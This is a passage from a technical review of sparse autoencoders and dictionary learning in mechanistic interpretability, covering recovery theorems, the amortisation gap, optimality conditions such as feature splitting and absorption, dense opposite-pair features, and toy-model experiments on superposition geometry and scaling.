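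$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2z_1}.$$

The proof resembles the one for matching pursuit. Every active feature has a reading of at least $z_k-k\mu z_1$, every inactive one has a reading of at most $k\mu z_1$, and the condition ensures that the first bound exceeds the second. When the active features are equally strong, the condition allows about the same $k$ as the classical bound. But if the strongest is ten times as strong as the weakest, the condition guarantees recovery only up to $k=2$, even for a dictionary of the Gemma Scope shape with coherence at the Welch bound.

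Makhzani and Frey argue that since the trained encoder finds the right features, the learned dictionary "must be sufficiently incoherent". But low coherence is a sufficient condition for finding the right features, and not a necessary one. With $k=1$, for example, the largest reading always belongs to the right feature unless two directions coincide or are opposite, so the encoder finds the right feature every time even if the dictionary's coherence is 0.9. Successful reconstruction therefore doesn't show that coherence is low.

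Recovering a code also requires finding how strong each active feature is. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a one-pass encoder, meaning a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, cannot recover the whole code for every sparse input. They assume that $F$ exceeds $n$, that two or more features can be active together in any combination, and that the directions are far enough apart for an unrestricted method to recover every code. They call the encoder's shortfall from the best codes the amortisation gap.

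For a ReLU encoder, a few lines show why. To return the right strength for feature $i$ whatever else is active, its encoder row must have inner product 1 with $d_i$ and 0 with every other direction. For all features at once, this means

$$W_{\text{enc}}D = I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix with $F$ rows. But $W_{\text{enc}}$ has only $n$ columns, so the product has rank at most $n$, while the identity has rank $F$. As *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) puts the general point, the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and well enough trained.

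Mendoza-Smith's experiments give an idea of the gap's size. He kept the dictionary of the ordinary Pythia-70M autoencoder fixed and replaced its encoder with matching pursuit. The relative error fell from 0.343 to 0.270, but matching pursuit ran about 21,000 times slower. The gap could also affect the feature directions, since training adjusts the decoder to the codes the encoder actually produces.

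Training may still fail to find the true dictionary. Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, studied a ReLU autoencoder with tied weights on data from a known dictionary with low coherence. If the weights are close to the true directions and the offsets are suitable, the hidden layer identifies exactly the active features with high probability. Near the true dictionary, the average gradient of the reconstruction error also becomes negligible as $F$ grows. Training that reaches this region should therefore stay there, but the theorem does not cover training from a random start. The gradient result also requires coherence below roughly $1/k^2$, which is stricter than the classical condition, and the simulations had only about one or two active features out of as many as 4,096.

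*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* goes further in one respect.

This 2025 paper proves that a training procedure that adapts the units' offsets recovers all the true features if the activations follow a statistical model with more features than dimensions.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, look for the dictionary that minimises reconstruction error. They assume tied weights, no offsets, no sparsity penalty, and overlapping true directions that form opposite pairs or polygons. They prove in their first theorem that the true directions are optimal under these assumptions, but show that the codes can still be wrong. In one example, three directions at 120° in the plane have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

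The autoencoder causes only part of that loss. The activation is also ambiguous, as in the earlier colour example, because the strengths 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce it too, and sparse coding would return them instead of the true ones. The one-pass encoder doesn't find even those strengths. The theorem also seems too broad, because it allows any number of hidden units from $F$ upwards. With a plain ReLU, four units pointing up, down, left and right reconstruct every point of the plane perfectly, whatever the true features are. The three true directions leave an error in the example, so they can't be optimal once a fourth unit is available.

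Cui and colleagues prove that under extreme sparsity, where two features are almost never active together, the true directions are optimal and the codes are exactly right. With exactly $F$ hidden units, they also prove that no other solution is optimal. This assumes that no two true directions have a positive cosine. A space of $n$ dimensions can contain at most $2n$ such directions, so in 2,304 dimensions the result covers at most 4,608 features.

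Training may converge to a different dictionary even when the true one is optimal. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the training problem as piecewise biconvex. As long as the same units stay active, the loss is convex in the decoder for a fixed encoder and convex in the encoder for a fixed decoder, but not in both together. Such a loss can have spurious minima, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss although a better solution exists elsewhere.

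A dictionary that Garfinkle and Hillar use as a counterexample shows how one can arise. Two features never occur together, one unit points halfway between them, and a second unit is dead, so it receives no gradient. If the two features are equally common and equally strong, turning the live unit towards one of them raises the error on the other by as much as it lowers the error on the first. Reconstruction error alone therefore doesn't move the live unit. This is why it helps to reset dead units during training, as Mendoza-Smith did.

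### A decoder designed around a guarantee

Mendoza-Smith tried to build suitable geometry into the decoder. In his Expander SAE, each feature direction has only $q$ non-zero entries out of $n$. Their positions are random and fixed before training, so training adjusts only their values. The encoder is the transpose of the decoder, followed by TopK.

The name comes from expander graphs, in which every small set of nodes has many distinct neighbours. Here it means that any set of up to $2k$ directions touches many different coordinates: at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the number it would touch if no two directions shared one. The proof also needs the entries of each direction to be of similar size. Let $\beta$ be $\sqrt q$ times the largest absolute entry in the decoder, so that $\beta=1$ if all the non-zero entries are equally large. If

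$$2\beta^2\varepsilon<1,$$

then every code with at most $k$ active features is the only such code for its activation. Contributions can cancel only on coordinates that several directions share, and the condition limits how much they share, so no combination of $2k$ directions can cancel completely. For matching pursuit to find the code, he requires $\beta^2\varepsilon(2k+1)<1$, which for $k=64$ means that $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.8%.

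Mendoza-Smith estimated both of these conditions on the trained Pythia-70M autoencoders, where $n=512$, and found them violated at every setting he tested. With $q=50$ and $k=64$, for example, a set of 128 directions has 6,400 non-zero entries but only 512 coordinates, so at least 92% of the entries must share a coordinate with an earlier one. The uniqueness theorem requires that share to be below 50%. He presents the theorems as motivation for the design and does not claim that their guarantees cover the trained models.

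The restriction greatly reduces storage but also reduces accuracy. The table compares the sparsest version, with $q=7$, to an ordinary autoencoder with the same $F$ and with $k=64$. Recovered performance measures how well the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. It is 1 if the model does as well as with the original activation and 0 if it does only as well as with the activation set to zero.

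| Model and layer | Fewer decoder values | Relative error: expander / ordinary | Recovered performance: expander / ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 73 times | 0.541 / 0.342 | 0.817 / 0.947 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 12 | 293 times | 0.764 / 0.489 | 0.828 / 0.983 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 12 | 293 times | 0.757 / 0.499 | 0.608 / 0.958 |

Part of the drop in performance comes from the encoder. Using matching pursuit on the same expander dictionaries raised recovered performance from 0.828 to 0.901 on Qwen and from 0.608 to 0.726 on Llama. Denser columns also narrowed the gap, with the relative error on Pythia-70M falling to 0.415 at $q=200$.

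In a control experiment, Mendoza-Smith kept $q=200$ but confined the non-zero entries of every direction to one of two fixed blocks of coordinates, so about half of all features had them in exactly the same positions. The relative error rose from 0.415 to 0.518, and the share of dead features rose from 0.7% to 6.2%. Spreading the non-zero entries over different coordinates helped in practice, even though the theorem that motivated it cannot apply at this setting.

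## Theory: what an optimal dictionary must look like

Recovery theorems begin with true features and ask whether sparse coding finds them. The theory behind the objective claim starts from the training loss instead and works out what any dictionary that minimises it must look like. Gribonval and Schnass derived conditions of this kind in 2010 for dictionaries with as many directions as dimensions. Dorrell adapts their technique to wide dictionaries with non-negative codes, and minimises

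$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-Dz-b\|_2^2+2\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|_1 .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data, and the columns of $D$ have length 1. The factor of 2 is there only to simplify later formulas. The codes can take any non-negative values because no encoder restricts them.

### The convex hull condition

A dictionary is not optimal if a small change leaves every reconstruction the same but lowers the total average strength of the codes. Suppose two features have directions with cosine $c$, and feature 2 has average strength $m_2$ over the data. Suppose we replace $d_2$ by $d_2+\varepsilon d_1$ and $z_1$ by $z_1-\varepsilon z_2$, with $\varepsilon$ small. The two changes cancel in the reconstruction, and the average strength of feature 1 falls by $\varepsilon m_2$. The second direction is now longer by about $\varepsilon c$, so scaling it back to length 1 raises the average strength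 of feature 2 by about $\varepsilon c\,m_2$. The total therefore falls by about $\varepsilon m_2(1-c)$.

But strengths cannot be negative. If feature 2 is ever on while feature 1 is off, the new $z_1$ would drop below zero. To prevent this, we would have to add a constant to $z_1$ on every input and use the offset $b$ to cancel it. If $M$ is the largest strength of feature 2 while feature 1 is off, the constant raises $z_1$ by $\varepsilon M$, and the change is a net improvement only if $m_2(1-c)>M$.

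The opposite change adds a share of $z_2$ to $z_1$ and costs $\varepsilon m_2(1-c)$. But if the two features are never off together, the new $z_1$ is always positive, and we can lower it everywhere by $\varepsilon L$, where $L$ is the smallest strength of feature 2 while feature 1 is off. An optimal dictionary must therefore satisfy

$$\frac{L}{m_2}\ \le\ 1-c\ \le\ \frac{M}{m_2}.$$

Dorrell proves the general version, which allows changes that mix in all the other features at once. Normalise each strength as $\tilde z_j = z_j/m_j-1$, so that it equals −1 when feature $j$ is off and averages zero over the data. Let $c_i$ be the list of cosines between $d_i$ and every direction in the dictionary. Then

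$$-c_i\ \in\ \operatorname{conv}\{\tilde z : z_i=0\},$$

where conv stands for the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of a collection of points. In words, collect the normalised codes of all inputs on which feature $i$ is off. The cosines of its direction, with their signs reversed, must be a weighted average of those codes.

Independent sparse features satisfy the condition at any angle. Suppose feature 2 is on for 10% of inputs, always at strength 1, and independently of feature 1. Then $L=0$ and $M/m_2=10$, while $1-c$ is at most 2. If the features are never off together and $L$ is half of $m_2$, any cosine above 0.5 is unstable, because the two directions then explain much of the same data and merging them has a net benefit. Correlation alone does not cause instability, as long as the two features are sometimes off together and each sometimes fires strongly without the other.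 When Dorrell trained two-feature dictionaries on small datasets of these kinds, the learned features mixed the original ones only at the angles where the condition predicted mixing.

For mutually exclusive categories the condition has a simple exact form. Let category $j$ be active on a fraction $q_j$ of inputs, with some inputs in no category. The condition is then

$$\sum_{j\neq i}q_j\,(1-c_{ij})\le 1\quad\text{for every } i .$$

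Orthogonal directions always satisfy this condition, and so does every other arrangement if each category is active on fewer than half of the inputs. The condition relates the angles to how features fire together, but it barely constrains the angles between rare features, so it gives no reason to expect them to be nearly orthogonal. It also can't be checked from the decoder matrix alone.

### Splitting and absorption

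If "labrador" fires only when "dog" does, then $M=0$ and the condition requires a cosine of 1, which two distinct directions cannot have.

If the two directions are orthogonal and both features have strength 1, representing a labrador with a separate unit for each feature takes a total strength of 2. A single unit along $d_1+d_2$, scaled to length 1, produces the same activation at strength $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, so the loss is lower.

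A dictionary can make this saving in two ways. In feature splitting, a wider dictionary replaces the general "dog" feature with one unit for each kind of dog. Bricken and colleagues saw this with text in base64, an encoding of data as letters and digits. A small autoencoder had one feature for base64, and larger ones had separate features for its digits, its letters and its encoded ASCII text. In feature absorption, the dictionary keeps a "dog" unit, but that unit stays off on labradors because the labrador unit's direction already includes the dog direction. Both produce mutually exclusive features, which easily satisfy the condition.

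Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found absorption in the Gemma Scope autoencoders' features for the first letter of a word. A unit that seems to detect words starting with S may fail to fire on "short", where a more specific unit fires instead. They measured splitting with a classifier that could read only $k$ units, and counted a letter's feature as split if allowing one more unit made the classifier much better at spotting that letter. Going from one unit to two produced this improvement for L but not for N. Splitting was more common in sparser autoencoders, and absorption was more common in both wider and sparser ones.

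They also proved that absorption lowers the loss when the specific feature fires only when the general one does. Earlier in 2024, Till had argued that an autoencoder with enough units should represent combinations of features instead of the features themselves. Dorrell's condition covers both arguments and requires no assumption about true features.

Both outcomes also change the angles between directions. In the example, the absorbed labrador direction has cosine 0.71 with "dog", although the two true directions are orthogonal. After splitting, the "labrador" and "poodle" units each include the dog direction and have cosine 0.5 with each other. So a cluster of overlapping directions in a trained dictionary may come from orthogonal features that the loss has combined.

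### What may stay in the residual

Real dictionaries miss part of every activation. Suppose the missing part contains a pattern along the unit direction $u$, with strength $s$, which we shift to have mean zero, and variance $\sigma^2$. Adding some of $s$ to the code of feature $i$ might improve the reconstruction, at the price of a higher constant to keep the code non-negative. Dorrell shows that this is never worthwhile only if

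$$-\,d_i\cdot u\ \in\ \frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}\,\operatorname{conv}\{s : z_i=0\}.$$

A heavier penalty $\lambda$ widens the permitted range. A missing pattern that varies widely while feature $i$ is off can stay missing.

Hierarchical features can again violate the condition. If the dictionary contains "dog" but lacks "labrador", then $s$ is at its lowest value whenever "dog" is off, so the hull shrinks to a single point and an orthogonal labrador direction fails the condition. The "dog" direction has to tilt towards labradors, since it must represent all the dogs that the dictionary doesn't distinguish. In a looser hierarchy, where yellow things are brightest in daytime and faint otherwise, an optimal dictionary can contain "daytime" and omit "yellow", unless the two directions point away from each other. A learned direction can therefore deviate from the true one because of features missing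 from the dictionary.

### Dense features and opposite pairs

We can also use the same loss to predict how a dictionary represents signals that are almost always present, such as a token's position in the text. When the data are a single number $x$, Dorrell shows that the optimum needs at most two directions, however many units are available, and that if there are two, they are exact opposites.

The offset $b$ explains why. With a small penalty, the total strength used to encode an input is its distance from $b$, so the best $b$ is the median of the data. Suppose $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1. One unit could encode it with $b=-1$, at an average strength of 1. Two opposite units with $b=0$ would reduce the average strength to 0.5. If more than half of the inputs sit at the lowest value, that value is the median and one unit is enough. A variable that is active less than half the time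 therefore gets one direction, while a denser one gets two opposite directions. When Dorrell simulated a single variable with ten units available, only two became active.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, had found such pairs in language models. They called a unit dense if it fired on more than 10% of tokens, and scored each unit $i$ by

$$\max_{j\neq i}\ \cos(e_i,e_j)\cdot\cos(d_i,d_j),$$

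where $e_i$ is its row of the encoder. A score near 1 means that some other unit is nearly opposite in both encoder and decoder. Two near-duplicates would score just as high, but Sun and colleagues checked for them and found none. Most dense units scored above 0.9, particularly those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern held in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, at several layers, both for TopK autoencoders and for ones with a JumpReLU, which sets a strength to zero unless it passes a learned threshold. One pair consistently captured most of the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most.

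Sun and colleagues also removed the subspace spanned by the dense units from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. It learned almost no dense units. Removing the subspace of an equally large set of sparse units did not have this effect. The dense signals therefore come from the language model. The autoencoder represents such a signal by two opposite directions because it cannot use negative strengths. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense units, and they warn that these units may span the right subspace without lining up with the model's own directions.

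Opposite pairs should be rare in the dictionary as a whole, because few features are dense. In an online comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI reported counts for a TopK autoencoder trained on GPT-4, with 256,000 features and $k=256$. Only 286 features (about 0.1%) had a cosine similarity below −0.9 with another feature, and 1,314 (about 0.5%) had one below −0.7. This is consistent with the prediction, but he didn't say how often these features fire, so the counts don't show whether the paired features are dense.

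The derivation relies on a penalty on activation strengths. TopK autoencoders lack this penalty but still learn the pairs, probably because a central offset still helps. For tokens near the middle of the range, both units can stay off with little loss of accuracy, which frees one of the $k$ active places for another feature. Researchers reported on Transformer Circuits, Anthropic's interpretability site, that TopK autoencoders had more high-density features than comparable standard ones. In some runs with larger $k$, several features fired on 20–50% of tokens.

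### Very wide dictionaries

Under this loss, wider dictionaries keep splitting features until each input has just one active unit. If two units with different directions are active on the same input, a third unit that points along their weighted sum can replace both at lower total strength, for the same reason as in the labrador example. With enough units, this replacement always lowers the loss. Bach and colleagues showed in 2008 that giving every data point its own direction is globally optimal.

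Fewer directions usually suffice, because inputs on the same ray from the offset $b$ can share a unit and inputs less than $\lambda$ from $b$ need none. When $\lambda$ is very small, the best $b$ is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Dorrell trained 30 units on points arranged in a cross in the plane, and only four became active, one for each arm. On a line, only two rays leave any point, so the directions form an opposite pair. When a solution satisfies the first-order conditions, adding a unit can lower the loss only if some input has a residual longer than $\lambda$.

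Language model activations are unlikely to fall on a manageable number of rays, so splitting should continue as the dictionary grows, including where a single feature varies along a curve. Inputs that point in similar directions from $b$ then get similar feature directions. The best very wide dictionary under this loss is therefore highly coherent, and its geometry reflects the shape of the data cloud, whatever features produced it. No real autoencoder comes near this limit. For example, guaranteeing that every local optimum is global requires about $N^2/2$ units for $N$ data points, or about $3\times10^{19}$ units for the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used.

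### A test on GPT-2

Dorrell checked the hull condition on an ordinary L1 autoencoder with 24,576 features, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Using about 65,000 OpenWebText tokens, he tested all 14 million ordered pairs of the 3,700 features that fired on more than 0.5% of tokens and found no violations. He also found none in sets of up to 100 features, though he searched only around the 25 features closest to violating the condition.

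However, a pair of features can pass this condition even when one is nested in the other on almost every token. As Dorrell points out, a single token on which the specific feature fires without the general one can be enough. A feature that fires at a steady strength on 0.5% of tokens has $M/m_2=200$, and the condition never requires more than 2, so even one such activation at a hundredth of the usual strength would be enough.

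The theory also predicts that, at an optimum, the residual along a feature's direction equals the penalty $\lambda$ whenever that feature is active, because the penalty shrinks every strength. Dorrell estimated the training penalty at 2.32 in these units. The trained autoencoder's measured residuals were close to this value, at 2.38 for the typical feature and between 2.07 and 2.70 for 90% of features.

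To see whether the hull condition can fail, he applied the autoencoder to data it had not been trained on. He found no violations among pairs on C4, the Pile or English Wikipedia, which are all mostly English text, but he did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. A feature that responds to foreign words within English text fires almost constantly on French, so features for English grammar that fire there are nested inside it. On code, a feature for stray spaces in prose fires on all the indentation.

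The results for other layers of GPT-2 are less regular.

| Layer the autoencoder was applied to | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 (trained) | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating pairs | 146 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Unexplained variance | 77% | 47% | 30% | 14% | 25% | 138% |

At layer 10, the reconstruction is worse than predicting the mean, but only three pairs fail. At layer 6, 18 of the 22 failures involve the same general feature. The residual condition gives a different ranking. It holds by as wide a margin on French and German as on English, but fails on code. This autoencoder fails narrowly, with four features over the limit by 1–5%. A much narrower autoencoder with 768 features failed clearly, and would pass only with a penalty up to 1.9 times the one used in training. The two checks can show that a dictionary no longer suits its data. They provide little evidence about whether the dictionary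 was right for the data it was trained on, because hierarchies that the loss has already split or absorbed there cause no violation.

### Encoders, TopK and the return of general features

The theory ignores the encoder, so an autoencoder might be unable to produce the codes that the loss prefers. Absorption doesn't run into this problem. In the dog example, the encoder row $d_1-d_2$ gives 1 on other dogs and 0 on labradors, and the row $\sqrt2\,d_2$ gives 0 and $\sqrt2$, which are exactly the absorbed codes. A ReLU encoder can also compute the optimal codes in the one-dimensional case, but it can't in general, because of the amortisation gap.

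TopK makes a bigger difference because it doesn't penalize activation strengths and only limits the number of active units to $k$. Separate units for "dog" and "labrador" take up two of the $k$ slots, while a combined unit takes up one. Combining them helps when slots are scarce but gains nothing when there are slots to spare, so the argument against hierarchies depends on $k$.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, build on this kind of constraint. Unlike Dorrell, they assume that true features exist and that at most a fixed number are active at once. They prove that dictionaries too small to hold all the features still recover the most common ones, given the right $k$ and sufficiently varied data. Larger dictionaries recover more features. A version of the theory for hierarchical features predicts that general features lost at medium dictionary widths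 return at large ones.

They tested this with TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features, trained on the outputs of two text embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the feature directions at width 4,096 had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every wider dictionary. For one of the models, the table gives the share of inputs beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as" on which the general "starts with a" feature fired.

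| Dictionary width | $k$ | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general feature breaks up and then returns, and the widest dictionary contained 114,762 pairs of a general and a more specific feature. This contradicts the idea that wider dictionaries only split features, but not Dorrell's result, which concerns the L1 loss. Width isn't the whole explanation, since $k$ rose with it. When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower autoencoders the same $k$ as the widest, the dip disappeared, and they suggest that too small a $k$ may be the main cause of splitting.

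The median cosine among the directions that best detected prefixes starting with "a" also fell, from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at width 131,072. We would expect this if the narrower dictionary had mixed the general direction into the specific ones. But $k$ also doubled, from 64 to 128, so we can't separate the effect of width from that of sparsity in this comparison.

Even with a generous $k$, TopK does not fix the directions of nested features. If feature 2 fires only when feature 1 does, then for any $t\ge0$

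$$z_1d_1+z_2d_2=(z_1+t z_2)\,d_1+z_2\,(d_2-t d_1).$$

Both sides give the same activation, with the same features active on the same inputs, but the angle between the two directions depends on $t$. The L1 penalty differs between these versions because their total feature strengths differ. TopK's reconstruction error is the same for all of them, so two dictionaries can be equally good under TopK, with every feature firing on the same inputs, and still have different angles between their feature directions.

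## Experiments in which the true features are known

In a synthetic experiment, the researcher chooses the true features and can compare them with what the model learns. Some of these experiments examine how a network arranges more features than it has dimensions. Others train an autoencoder on activations built from known features and test whether it finds them.

### Polygons and opposite pairs

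The toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which produced the pentagon described earlier, does nothing except squeeze $F$ feature strengths into $n$ dimensions and then try to read them back:

$$x = Ga,\qquad \hat a=\mathrm{ReLU}(G^{\top}x+b).$$

Here $a$ is the list of feature strengths, and column $g_i$ of $G$ is the network's direction for feature $i$. Each feature is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error in the strengths, weighted by each feature's importance.

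If only feature $i$ is present, at strength 1, and all features are equally important, the error is

$$\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|g_i\|^2+b_i)\big)^2+\sum_{j\ne i}\mathrm{ReLU}(g_i\cdot g_j+b_j)^2 .$$

The first term is small if the network represents the feature well, and the second is interference. A negative overlap doesn't increase the loss here because the ReLU removes it, and a slightly negative offset removes small positive overlaps too. Without the ReLU, overlaps of either sign increase the loss, and representing more than $n$ features never reduces it.

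A case with two equally important features and one dimension shows why sparsity matters. Suppose each feature is present with probability $p$. The network could represent one feature and always guess the average strength of the other, which gives an average squared error of $p/3-p^2/4$. Or it could give the two features opposite directions. It then makes errors only when both are present, and the average squared error is $p^2/3$. Opposite directions are better whenever $p$ is below 4/7, and at $p=0.05$ their error is 19 times smaller. Elhage and colleagues compared these arrangements while varying sparsity and relative importance, and found sharp switches between them in both their formulas and trained networks.

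They then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, the networks used half a dimension per feature, because the features formed opposite pairs. To see what individual features were doing, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a feature as

$$\frac{\|g_i\|^2}{\sum_j(\hat g_i\cdot g_j)^2},$$

where $\hat g_i$ is $g_i$ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. The values clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a particular shape.

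| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel one another settle on a sphere. A network with many dimensions contains many such groups in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so features in different groups don't interfere.

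The claim about interference has to be more specific than "all cosines are small", because a network built entirely from opposite pairs of features has a coherence of 1, the worst possible value. Its root-mean-square cosine equals the Welch bound, as it would if the overlap were spread evenly, but each feature overlaps with only one other, and the ReLU can filter out that overlap because it is negative.

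The regular shapes depend on the features being interchangeable. Five features in a plane, each present 5% of the time, form a regular pentagon. Making one feature rarer distorts the pentagon at first. Once that feature is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement is two pairs of opposite directions, and the network no longer represents the rare feature. Gradient descent often got stuck in a worse arrangement, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the best result.

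Correlations between features also change their arrangement. When two features always occurred together, the trained networks placed them at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. Features that never occurred together ended up opposite each other. This makes sense because a negative overlap between two features destroys information only when both are present. In a network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten co-occurring features, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal to each other, although the network as a whole was in superposition. When co-occurring pairs were also frequent, the two directions merged into one that represented the sum of the two features.

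Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the regular shapes were partly specific to their toy network. They expected superposition in real networks to be less uniform, and said they were far from having a theory of it.

### When overlap helps

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of network but takes the correlations between features from real text. Each feature is one of the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the". A feature has strength 1 if its word occurs in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and 0 if it doesn't, so the true features are known exactly.

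They found that interference can help. In the smallest possible case, two features always occur together at equal strength, and the network gives both the same direction in a single dimension, with length $1/\sqrt2$. Each feature's reading then gets half of its value from the feature itself and half from the other, so both readings are exactly right without a ReLU. More generally, if the data vary in at most $n$ independent directions, the best network without a ReLU reconstructs everything perfectly (with the averages subtracted), and the interference on feature $i$ is

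$$\sum_{j\ne i}(g_i\cdot g_j)\,a_j=(1-\|g_i\|^2)\,a_i ,$$

which is exactly what its own signal lacks. This solution also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of its directions add up to $n$, compared with about $F$ if every feature has a direction of length 1. Weight decay, a common training method that shrinks weights, therefore favours it.

Real text satisfies the condition on variation only approximately, so the networks combined the two mechanisms. "Christmas" alone produced a reading of only 0.2. In 81% of the passages with "Christmas", other words such as "December" brought the reading closer to 1. When the related words appeared without "Christmas", a negative offset and the ReLU suppressed the false reading.

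The learned directions reflected these patterns of co-occurrence. At $n=200$, words with related meanings formed clusters, and the science cluster contained smaller ones for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. At $n=800$ the clustering was weaker, but it returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order because neighbouring months occur together more often than distant ones. Researchers have found similar circles in language models. A linear readout recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, so recovering them hardly required the ReLU.

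These results fit the earlier ones on correlated features if we account for the number of available dimensions. In a synthetic version with twelve "months", the ReLU network produced the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, opposite pairs when it had between six and ten, and orthogonal directions when it had twelve. A single network can also contain several regimes. In one setting with $n=800$ and an $R^2$ threshold of 0.5, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a non-linear one. More than half of the vocabulary was in neither group.

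The clusters don't show that a network represents individual words accurately. Even words with an $R^2$ below 0.3 were in the right semantic region, because the network placed them along directions they share with related words. The network may still be unable to detect whether a particular word was present.

Geometric structure can also arise without any correlation between inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to say where one American city lies relative to another, such as to its north-west. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the data contained no pattern of co-occurrence between cities. The network still learned a map. A linear readout fitted on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Keeping only the map's directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. The features here are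 the two coordinates, and each city is a point with a value on each. A pattern in a network's directions may therefore come from the statistics of the data or from a quantity that the network uses in its computation.

Word counts are still much simpler than the features of a language model. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles in a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, but they had trained it to list the words it had seen so far, a task close to the original one.

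### How overlap changes with width

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained the same kind of network with up to 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions to measure how its error falls as it gets wider. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. Networks trained with ordinary decay dropped most features, while those trained with a reversed version that pulled every direction towards length 1 represented nearly all of them.

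In the first group, the error came from the dropped features, so how fast it fell depended on how common they were. In the second, the error was roughly proportional to $1/n$ for three quite different distributions of feature frequency, with fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. Liu and colleagues attribute this to geometry, since interference adds an error proportional to the squared overlap, and the mean squared cosine between many directions in $n$ dimensions is about $1/n$. If a few features are far more common than the rest, the error falls faster than $1/n$.

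About $n^2/2$ features, the more frequent ones, had directions longer than 1. This number is close to the largest possible size of an equiangular tight frame. The mean squared cosine between these directions was close to the square of the Welch bound, but random directions would come close to it too. The absolute cosines are better evidence that the arrangement was not random, because they varied less than they would by chance, at least when the features were about equally common. When frequencies were very uneven, the absolute cosines could vary more.

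To check the result in language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the output matrix, which turns the last activation into a score for every token. Across four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), the mean squared cosine between these directions fell roughly as $1/n$, as it would for random directions, though the data were too noisy to fit a line. They also fitted the models' prediction loss on four collections of text as a constant plus a term proportional to $1/n^{\alpha}$, and found $\alpha=0.91\pm0.04$.

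The match with the toy network is suggestive, but wider language models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the models' layers contribute their own loss. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the output matrix but do not identify what makes the loss fall throughout the network. The measurements also don't concern the features that autoencoders are used to find in the middle layers.

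### Autoencoders that learn combinations

In 2024, researchers tested Till's argument that autoencoders learn combinations of features. They trained a toy network with two dimensions on four features, which can be thought of as two colours and two shapes. Every input had one colour and one shape. The network put the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. The researchers then trained autoencoders on the network's activations, using an L1 penalty.

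The autoencoders mostly learned one diagonal direction for each combination, such as "red circle". When colour and shape always had equal strength, only one of the five training runs shown in detail found any of the true features. When the two strengths were independent, the autoencoders learned the diagonals even more cleanly.

When the colour and shape have equal strengths, the penalty is lower for the diagonal directions, for the same reason that it was lower for a combined labrador unit. If the colour has strength $s$ and the shape has strength $t$, the activations total $s+t$ with separate units and $\sqrt2\max(s,t)$ with the diagonal directions. If the strengths are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, these totals average 1 and 0.94, so the average penalty is still lower for the diagonals.

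The researchers also tried inputs with only a colour or only a shape. At strength 1, such an input needs a total activation of 1 with the true directions and 1.41 with the diagonals. If strengths are independent, the true directions need less activation overall once these inputs make up more than 22% of the data. In the experiment, these inputs made up 75% of the data, and more of the autoencoders found the true features, but not reliably. For a small penalty, the objective no longer explains these failures, which suggests that training got stuck.

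Adding a penalty on the cosine similarities between the learned directions did not help. The diagonal dictionary is the true one rotated by 45°, so the two have the same cosine matrix, and no measure based only on the angles between directions can distinguish them.

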